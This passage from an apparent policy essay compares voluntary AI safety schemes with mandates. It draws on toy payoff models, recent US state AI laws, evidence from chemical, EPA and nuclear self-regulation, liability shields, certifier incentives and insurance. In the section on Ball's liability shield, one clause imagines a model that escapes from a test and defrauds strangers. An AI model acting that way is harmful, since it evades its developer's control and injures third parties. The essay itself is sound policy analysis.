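This is fairly good news for pollution control, because a cut by any company counts towards the total. AI safety work often doesn't add up in the same way, since one careless developer can cause a disaster whatever its rivals do.

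The result also depends on the tax, which would cost the companies much more than making the cuts. If the law simply required each company to cut 2 units, each would earn 96, so neither would choose to make both companies' cuts and earn 84. Dawson and Segerson note that full participation is then the only stable way to meet the target voluntarily, and that the companies gain nothing from avoiding the law. An ordinary safety mandate is closer to this case, so we shouldn't count on a few public-spirited developers to do the others' share.

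### Doing just enough to head off a law

A company can also improve its conduct before a regulator offers it anything. In a model that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett published in 2000, companies do this to make legislation less likely. Dawson and Segerson observe that in that model every company free rides by doing too little, rather than some doing their share and others doing nothing.

Whether the public gains from such pre-emption depends on what the government would otherwise have achieved. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the company first does some of the work on its own initiative. The regulator then proposes an agreement and, if that fails, seeks a law. The regulator can make the law more likely to pass by putting more effort into the case for it, but has less reason to do so if the company has already done part of the work.

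For example, with the rising costs from before, suppose each unit of safety work is worth 2 to society, so q units have a net benefit of 2q − q²/100. The net benefit reaches its maximum of 100 at 100 units. Suppose also that the regulator must spend 125p² to give the law a probability p of passing. If the company has done nothing, the regulator does best with p = 0.4. If the company has already done 30 units, society already has a net benefit of 51, so the law would add only 49 and the best p falls to about 0.2.

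| | Company does nothing first | Company does 30 units first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law if there is no agreement | 40% | 20% |
| Average net benefit if the regulator can only seek a law | 20 | 56 |
| Largest agreement the company would accept | 63 units | 52 units |
| Net benefit of that agreement | 86 | 77 |

The early work helps the public if the only alternative is an expensive attempt at legislation that may well fail. It does harm if the regulator could have used the full threat of legislation to obtain a stronger agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant prove both results for their model, but the second has an exception: early work makes no difference to welfare if the regulator can affect the law's strictness but not its chance of passing. They note that Lyon and Maxwell reached the opposite result in a model where the government tries legislation first and offers subsidies afterwards.

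In this model, the early work is permanent, but AI developers can rewrite a voluntary safety policy once political interest fades. Pre-emption is much less attractive to the public if the company can later undo its voluntary measures.

California's experience is consistent with the idea that voluntary safety work leads to a less strict law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 became law a year after the veto, when the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. But this is weak evidence that the frameworks led to the less strict law, because a veto can have many causes.

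### Weak rules on the wrong companies

A law can reduce safety if it is weak and applies to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance into a medical chatbot. The developer sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise.

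In the simplest version, each party pays a cost equal to the square of the safety improvement it makes, and the product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety. The table shows what happens if they split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
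| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each improve safety by 0.25. A rule requiring the specialist to ensure the product reaches 0.40 makes the product less safe, even though it already exceeded that level, because the developer can now do nothing and leave the specialist to make up the shortfall. The developer earns slightly more and the specialist earns much less. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some weak rule on the specialist that reduces safety, provided both companies receive part of the revenue.

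Stricter rules on both companies double the level of safety and raise both profits. The companies could not achieve this through promises alone, because once the developer had reached 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.50, and the developer would foresee this. The companies may therefore have good reason to ask for a law that binds them both. In a version where companies also choose how well the product performs, Laufer and colleagues report gains in both safety and performance, although only safety improves in the example they illustrate.

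The profits rise because customers pay for every improvement in safety. That may be true of a chatbot's everyday reliability, but customers pay much less for protection against disasters that would mostly harm other people. The warning about weak rules seems more robust, because it assumes only that a developer can leave the work to someone else.

### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

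A mandate can let companies write their own rules. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules suited to its business, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and the state punishes violations. The rules draw on the company's knowledge of its business, and the need for approval discourages the company from making them lenient.

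Three American states now have laws roughly like this. All three use a $500 million revenue threshold and place their main duties on large frontier developers, so they avoid the mistake of regulating only the specialists.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025, amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
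| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

California's law has the first and last parts of the scheme but not the middle one, because no agency has to approve a developer's framework. A large developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, according to the text that AGORA reproduces. But it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lower its standard shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old one. The law also gives developers some reason to promise less, because a developer that promises less has less to comply with.

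New York's act also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). It gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Depending on how the regulator uses those powers, New York could move closer to the full scheme.

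Illinois has gone furthest in checking developers' compliance. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. But according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits test companies against their own standards. Auditors can therefore catch violations of those standards but can do little if the standards are weak.

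The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. If the state catches half of all violations, a $1 million fine deters only those worth less than $500,000 to the company. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter more than the fine, and audits help mainly by making exposure more likely.

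Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment sharply cut the act's penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center, it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Developers deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme can expect similar bargaining over any law that threatens them, so the threat is weaker than the first draft of a bill suggests.

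Some developers did not oppose these laws. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among its supporters and several technology trade groups among its opponents. The NYU Stern Center reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry's lobbying against the Illinois law. This may be because a careful company gains from a law that binds its rivals or, less flatteringly, because such laws change little for companies that already do most of what they require.

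### The case for a power to block releases

Under all three laws, a developer could write a lenient framework, follow it exactly, pass its audit and release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous. Advocates of a stronger mandate want an outside body to set the standard, independent auditors to check each frontier model before release, and a regulator that can block any model that fails.

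They argue that competition overrides good intentions. In the first table of two rival companies, a developer earned 2 more by cutting corners, whatever its rival did. An executive who wants to be careful faces the same payoffs as one who does not, and may lose customers, investors and staff by holding back. We should therefore expect developers to abandon voluntary commitments when they become expensive, which is also when they matter most.

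To change this, a fine would have to exceed the gain from an early release, which could be billions of dollars. A power to block releases applies before anyone is hurt, and it removes that gain because a developer that skips the safety work cannot sell the model.

The audits have to be compulsory because the developers with the most to hide would decline a voluntary one. Developers also control most of the evidence and, judging by Burnat and Davidson's model, have little reason to be more open than they must be. Some object that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe, but advocates reply that aviation and medicine were in a similar position when their regulators first demanded proof, and that the demand gave companies a reason to pay for the science.

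This argument is strong for catastrophic risks, but a power to block is not the only thing that can work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may hold back without any authority to block them if the danger to themselves is great enough. Liability and mutual inspection can also change the payoffs. The case for blocking is best when most of the harm would fall on outsiders and exceed what a company could pay, because these alternatives are weakest then.

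A regulator with this power also needs tests that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones fail the tests. The regulator then blocks 4 of the 5 dangerous models, along with 19 safe ones. This is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping a dangerous model is more than about five times the harm of holding back a safe one. Preventing a plausible catastrophe easily meets that condition, but preventing many ordinary product faults does not. A narrow mandate that covers only extreme dangers would therefore avoid much of the over-regulation that critics fear.

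Blocking releases would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally for months before trying to sell it. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require them to get permission for that use. A state can also do little about a foreign developer that doesn't operate there, and domestic companies will point to such rivals when they ask for exemptions.

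Companies would also have more reason to lobby or befriend a regulator that could stop a billion-dollar product. Voluntary agreements don't avoid this problem. Hansen (1997) shows that such agreements can raise companies' costs and still leave society worse off, and describes a legislative veto as a partial safeguard.

The most practical objection is that legislatures may refuse to pass a strong mandate, in which case a voluntary scheme is better than nothing. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) similarly treats public voluntary programmes as weak tools that governments may use when political opposition rules out a tax. But the same opposition also weakens the threat of a law. In the first example, a government with only a 10% chance of passing its law could get at most 12.5 of the 100 units it wanted.

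## What happened when companies in other industries were free to join?

Governments that could not pass strict rules, or preferred not to, have often invited companies to improve voluntarily. By 2008, the United States had more than 200 regional and national environmental programmes of this kind, according to *Study* (2008), in the trade magazine Environmental Protection. The article reports that Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies of such programmes and found disappointing results. But the programmes had very different rules, and researchers have studied a few of them enough for us to ask which rules mattered.

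### Why members and outsiders are hard to compare

Companies that join a voluntary scheme may differ from those that don't even before the scheme has any effect. A scheme may attract companies with the worst records, which have the most to gain from looking respectable, as well as those that can meet its rules cheaply.

Suppose a scheme has no effect. Dirty plants emit 10 tonnes of pollution a year and would cut this to 6 anyway, because they have easy improvements to make. Clean plants emit 4 tonnes and would cut this to 3. If only the dirty plants join, members cut their pollution by 40% and outsiders by 25%, so the scheme seems to work. But members still emit twice as much as outsiders, so someone who compared only the final levels might conclude that the scheme does harm.

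To find the effect of joining a programme, we need to know what members would have done if they had stayed out. Researchers can't observe this, so they estimate it, and they often disagree about a programme's effect because they estimate it differently.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

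Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what members had to do but not what results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much, and it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never had, and antitrust law limited its use of other penalties.

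*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the association could improve its members' conduct without punishing them. This might have worked, because the association held thousands of meetings a year at which good companies could teach or embarrass bad ones. King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which manufacturers must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

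Members were larger and better known than outsiders and depended more on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than their size and line of business would predict, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than outsiders. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies. The difference in improvement was then no longer statistically significant. However, this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 companies to 160. The safest conclusion is that joining did not speed up improvement. The evidence that it slowed improvement is weaker, partly because members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start.

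Members of the programme kept improving at their old pace after 1990, while companies outside it sped up their improvement. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would still have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning critics' attention to the companies outside it.

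They also explain why a careless company might want to join. Membership made companies look alike, and after an accident a company could cite it as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Another weakness was that members had come together because of a threat to their shared reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion without changing how companies behave.

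Later researchers addressed self-selection with instrumental variables, which make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect the outcome. For example, conditions at a company's other plants may influence its decision to join without affecting pollution at the plant under study. If those conditions still predict that plant's pollution, membership is the likely reason. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) lists that study's result among those in which a programme led to worse outcomes.

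The record may be better on accidents than on routine emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrumental variable for joining, since it might push a company to join without changing how often its plants have accidents. Other researchers cite their work as evidence that such programmes can improve members' performance. A difference would make sense because an explosion damages the owner's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

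### A government programme that relied on pledges

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The agency invited 10,167 companies, and the 1,294 that accepted produced about 59% of the releases. Members had to file a plan, but their targets were not enforceable and they could drop out without penalty. In return for joining, they got a certificate, some publicity and technical advice.

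The country reached the 50% target a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their releases by 59% and non-members by 43%. But the programme also counted cuts companies had made between 1988 and 1991, before it existed, and two of the chemicals were already being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

The public hardly noticed which companies had joined, so their reasons for joining are not obvious. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) argue that companies hoped for gentler treatment from regulators, although the EPA said that members would not get it. In a sample of 325 manufacturers, about half of which joined, a recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced the number of inspections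 at a company's plants by 37%, or the chance of any inspection in a year by 26%, depending on the model. They estimate that it had also reduced the chance of an enforcement action by 44%.

To estimate how joining affected pollution, Innes and Sam first used each company's size, emissions, inspection record and other characteristics to predict whether it would join. A company that joined despite a low predicted chance of joining probably had a reason the data didn't show, such as a manager who already planned to cut pollution. They then used the gap between prediction and decision to separate the effect of joining from the effect of such reasons. They conclude that membership cut releases by more than 45% of members' earlier emissions.

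Between 70% and 85% of this reduction came in 1992, the first full year of the programme. Large cuts often require new equipment or processes, so this speed suggests that some of the work was already under way. But members in the sample had cut their releases by only 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for non-members, so they do not appear to have joined to take credit for cuts they had already completed.

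Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturers from 19 industry groups and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that emissions fell because of a trend independent of it. Innes and Sam also allow for changes over time and still find a large effect in a broader set of manufacturers, so the disagreement remains.

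*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) later compared plants within the companies that had joined. The EPA recognized a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so an individual plant gained nothing by making its own pledge. Among 2,034 plants belonging to 197 member companies, those that pledged cut their emissions no more than comparable plants that made no pledge. This is good evidence that a pledge without a reward or penalty changes little. It is weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, because a company that joined may have cut pollution at all its plants, whether or not they had pledged.

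The disagreement matters because regulators give up some oversight when they reward companies for joining. If Innes and Sam are right, the EPA got much cleaner air in return for fewer inspections, but if Vidovic and Khanna are right, it reduced inspections in return for cuts that companies would have made anyway. Mexico has openly offered a similar deal by letting companies with a "clean industry" certificate delay inspections and possible fines.

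### Do outside audits help?

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes, launched it in 1996. To get a certificate, a site must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibilities, and have a way to correct problems. It does not have to keep pollution below any particular level. Setting up the system and having an outsider audit it costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 a site, and the audits recur every year.

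The main reward for joining is a good reputation. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash report that a state official told them regulators regarded ISO 14001 as the "gold standard" among schemes of its type. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants that were large sources of air pollution, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured how much time each plant spent violating clean air rules in 2000 and 2001.

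Plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek a certificate, perhaps because those that always obeyed the rules had little to gain and those that never did found the standard too expensive. Potoski and Prakash therefore first modelled each plant's decision to join, much as Innes and Sam did, and took account of its violations in 1995 and 1996. They conclude that certification reduced the share of the year a plant spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days.

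In the averages they report, certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustments. One of these assumes that a plant's emissions affect whether it joins but are not otherwise connected to whether it obeys the law. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by pointing out that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not how much a plant may emit. Still, a plant with neglected equipment might both pollute more and break more rules. Certified plants also complied better under the other methods the researchers tried, so we can be more confident that certification helped than that the effect was 25 days.

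Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because it required outside audits. Auditors would deter deliberate violations, while the management system would catch those caused by ignorance. They had no direct evidence for this, but the chemical industry later provided a partial test. From 2005 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required Responsible Care members to get outside certification, modeled on ISO 14001's.

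Vidovic and colleagues compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, a method called difference-in-differences. If members' emissions had fallen by 30 tonnes after certification began and other plants' had fallen by 20 over the same period, the researchers would have attributed only the extra 10 to certification. In preliminary results covering 1995 to 2010, both groups' emissions fell, but certification made no statistically significant difference.

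Both results could be right, because one concerns legal violations and the other pollution. The auditors in both schemes check that a company has a working management system, not that it pollutes less. Such a system can help a company find out which laws it is breaking, but a company can also run an excellent system with modest goals. When Environmental Protection reported the disappointing results of the nine pooled studies, Darnall said that some companies outside the programmes may have had stronger goals than the members.

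### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The accident had hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, and a second one could have ended the industry, so each operator's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

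The chemical companies also shared a reputation, but that did not make Responsible Care work. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear power industry had fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. An operator that spent more on safety was therefore less likely to lose customers to one that spent less.

The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, the institute gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then inspect the member, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurer also took the institute's evaluations into account when it set premiums. An executive who ignored a private warning from the institute therefore risked regulatory action and higher premiums.

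The evidence for the institute's success is less systematic than the evidence on chemicals. Every American nuclear operator belonged to the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators had their own reasons to learn from the accident. We can learn from a detailed history like Rees's how members came under pressure to improve, but not how safe the plants would have become without the institute.

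### Which of these conditions does frontier AI have?

The programmes are too few, and differ in too many ways, for us to measure the effect of any single rule, but their failures and apparent successes fit a pattern. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King says that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially, and give members a place to discuss and revise the rules. In their earlier study, King and Lenox proposed that penalties come from "informed outsiders". An industry association faces legal limits on punishing its members, and companies might use its penalties against their rivals.

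The American testing centre CAISI and independent evaluators such as METR examine frontier AI models directly, which is closer to measuring a factory's emissions than to certifying its management system. Their work could therefore be more useful than an ISO 14001 audit, provided developers cannot decline important tests. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are more like the later version of Responsible Care, because auditors will judge each developer against standards it wrote itself.

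Penalties for AI developers are mostly missing. The White House accord of September 2026 has none, and the fines under the American state laws are small relative to the developers' size. No American regulator can block a frontier model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. An AI institute that discovered a dangerous practice at one of its members would therefore have no regulator with comparable power to report it to.

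There is less evidence about expulsion. Responsible Care threatened to expel members but never did, 33/50 had no penalties, and Potoski and Prakash found no clear way for ISO 14001 to punish members that broke its rules. The empty threat of expulsion did not work in the chemical industry, but we can't tell from these cases what a real threat would have achieved.

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers could all be harmed to some extent by an accident at one of them, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns, and there are few enough of them for each to watch the others. But they compete much more fiercely than electric utilities did. The nuclear institute and Responsible Care also both began after a disaster had made the danger obvious, whereas AI developers would have to act before one happened. If their main concern is reputation, they may put more effort into reassuring the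 public than into reducing the risk.

The results in other industries also give reason to expect only modest gains from voluntary programmes. A 2007 review of several such programmes, published in the magazine Resources, found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvement. The reviewers thought it hard to argue for a voluntary approach where society clearly wants major changes in behaviour. Spending a few weeks less in violation of clean air rules is a worthwhile gain for a factory, but a comparable gain would be inadequate for an AI developer whose single worst failure could be catastrophic.

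Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory. Researchers needed that inventory to discover that Responsible Care members were improving no faster than outsiders. The law required both groups to report their emissions, and the records began before the programme did. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There are so few frontier developers that statistical comparisons would be weak even with good data. A government could still require the same safety tests and incident reports from every developer, whether or not it joins a scheme, and start collecting them before the scheme begins. Otherwise the public may have to rely on members' own accounts of how much they have improved.

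## What can members be given that outsiders cannot get?

The American 33/50 programme gave its members a certificate, some publicity and perhaps fewer inspections. Proposals for AI developers are more generous and include protection from lawsuits, cheaper insurance, the trust of business customers and legal permission to cooperate with rivals. The European code promises its signatories lighter scrutiny. In the earlier example of six developers, a benefit worth 3 to each of them could keep them all in the pact, as long as it cost less than that to provide. The cost of legal protection falls on the people whom the developers' products may harm.

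### Protection from lawsuits

If a criminal uses an AI model to empty someone's bank account, the victim may want to sue the developer, which has more money than the criminal. Such a suit would come under tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that developers almost certainly have some liability in tort already, though courts and legislatures have yet to settle how much. Ball would let them escape liability for misuse by joining a safety scheme:

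1. A government commission licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants a certificate picks a certifier and meets its published standards. The certifier audits the developer once a year.
3. While the developer keeps its certificate, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission reviews the certifiers periodically and can revoke the licence of a negligent one.

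The shield would not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover the developer's own use of its models, so a company whose model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers could still have to pay. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would apply as before.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since people who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Ball also expects victims to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most to blame. The AI agent Manus, for example, came from a Chinese startup but ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had caused harm with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame. Judges and juries with no special expertise would end up writing the first safety standards as they ruled on individual accidents.

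Suppose a developer expects misuse suits to cost it $100 million a year. The shield is then worth about that much to the developer, but it can cost victims less, because only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches them, according to Ball, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. This assumes that the shield doesn't make developers less careful.

### Does the shield remove the reason to be careful?

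Developers with a liability shield may become less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and reduces the expected harm from misuse from $50 million to $20 million. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will adopt the safeguard, because it saves $30 million in expected damages. A developer with a shield will adopt it only if the certifier requires it, and the certifier may not have thought of it. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly argues for liability because it rises automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which often knows best which ones are worth the money.

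This argument assumes that courts are fairly reliable. If the developer expects to pay for only half of the harm it could have prevented, the safeguard saves it $15 million and costs $20 million, so liability doesn't give it a reason to adopt the safeguard either. In this example, courts must make the developer pay for at least two-thirds of the harm. Much of the disagreement about shields is therefore about whether courts or certifiers would do the better job. There is little evidence about either, because courts have hardly begun to handle such cases and few certifiers exist.

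A legislature cannot easily make the shield more attractive without making the problem worse, because the threat of damages gives developers a reason to be careful. Ball suggests some weaker versions. The shield could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths, leaving developers liable for the worst harm. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. Ball accepts that some companies would then see too little benefit to join.

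A cap on damages is another compromise. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a company that runs an AI agent posts a bond and operates within limits approved by the people the agent affects. The company forfeits the bond if the agent causes verified harm, and faces unlimited liability if it goes outside the limits. Suppose there is a 10% chance of harm that would otherwise cost the company 200, and the bond is 50. Joining reduces its expected loss from 20 to 5. Halving the risk would then save it 2.5, compared with 10 without the cap, so the company keeps a quarter of its financial incentive to reduce the risk. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which limits its use for frontier models.

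Ball's scheme also guards against certifiers that attract business by being lenient. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it also raises an honest developer's risk of undeserved punishment, which makes joining less attractive, as the earlier model of penalties showed. Ball also wants to allow small certifiers in specialised fields. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that the threat is weak for these because they have few members to put pressure on each other. If a large certifier covered most of the major developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

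### What the states have tried

The nonprofit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when the proposal appeared, turned it into model legislation and backed California's SB 813. That bill would have shielded developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, it failed in 2026, but similar bills are likely to follow.

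Connecticut has enacted a much weaker version, a pilot programme with up to five certifiers. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). To apply, a certifier must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, ways to measure it and targets to meet. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) later replaced these provisions with substantially similar ones in another act.

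A certified developer may show its certificate to the court if a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only if the certifier checked for that kind of harm. It may not do so if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier or failed to make the corrections the certifier required. The certificate also has no weight in a case brought by the state.

This is worth something to a developer, though probably not much. If the certificate lowered its chance of losing a $100 million case from 40% to 30%, it would be worth $10 million. The developer would still have most of its reason to be careful. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only eighteen months after it begins. That may be long enough to learn how many companies want a certificate, but few lawsuits over certified models are likely to have finished by then.

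Other states have tied legal protection to published standards, with no certifier involved. Texas, for example, has a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's risk framework. Colorado's original AI act offered a similar defence and named ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as another acceptable framework. But Wiley Rein's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the state has since scaled the act back. Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers from product liability suits if they tested and audited their systems according to industry best practice and gave the state attorney general a data sheet on the risks they found.

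The state can easily offer these defences, but they make a poor member-only benefit. Courts often take industry standards into account anyway, so a developer can get some of the same protection without the statute or membership. The standards are also general guides to managing risk. Like the environmental standard ISO 14001, they can show that a company has an orderly process, but not that its product is safe. Fryc notes that courts have sometimes awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to fix it or warn anyone. A statutory defence without an exception for such cases would protect those manufacturers too.

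### Who pays the checker?

Most of these plans let the developer choose and pay its certifier. LawAI objects that this gives certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose a certifier earns $5 million a year from a client that would leave if the certifier were strict. If the certifier is lenient, there is a 10% chance that the state will find out and close its business, which is worth $40 million. Leniency therefore costs the certifier $4 million on average but keeps $5 million in revenue. The state would have to raise the chance of discovery above 12.5% to make strictness more profitable.

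The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers that report to federal overseers. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies hire and pay their auditors, so the comparison does not answer LawAI's objection.

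*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying certifiers for the unsafe companies they catch can go wrong. In its model, a private certifier can spend 1 unit on good tests and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies see which kind of certifier they have before they decide how to behave. In the dilemma zone of the earlier race model, a certifier that runs good tests can persuade them to be safe.

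If the government pays checkers a bounty of 1.2 for every unsafe company they catch, companies soon become safe and good checkers have nobody to catch. Good checkers then lose the 1 they spent on tests, while bad checkers lose nothing. So checkers stop investing in tests, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every checker 1.2 and withdrawing the money if the government finds that the checker missed an unsafe company.

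| Payment | Good checker's profit | Bad checker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 in every case, unless the checker misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The payment has to be larger than 1, the extra cost of good tests. If a bad checker sometimes caught unsafe companies by luck, the payment would have to be larger still. In the simulations, many but not all checkers invest in good tests under this scheme. Sometimes companies come to behave safely whatever the checker does. A bad checker then earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so checkers cut back on good tests, and unsafe behaviour can return.

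The government needs its own way to discover what checkers have missed. This is realistic for common failures, but the first sign that a checker missed a rare catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself. In the model, the government also pays the checkers and assigns each company to one, so companies cannot shop around for a lenient one. A state applying this result would probably have to choose the certifiers itself, perhaps paying them from a levy on developers.

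### Insurance

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money, whereas a certifier may lose only a client. Insurance can also be a benefit of membership, as when the nuclear operators' mutual insurer considered their institute's safety evaluations when setting premiums.

An insurer can lower premiums for careful customers, inspect them, make them bear part of any loss, or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. Insurance has the most room to do so where companies would otherwise have too little reason to be careful, for instance because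 they could not pay for the damage they might cause.

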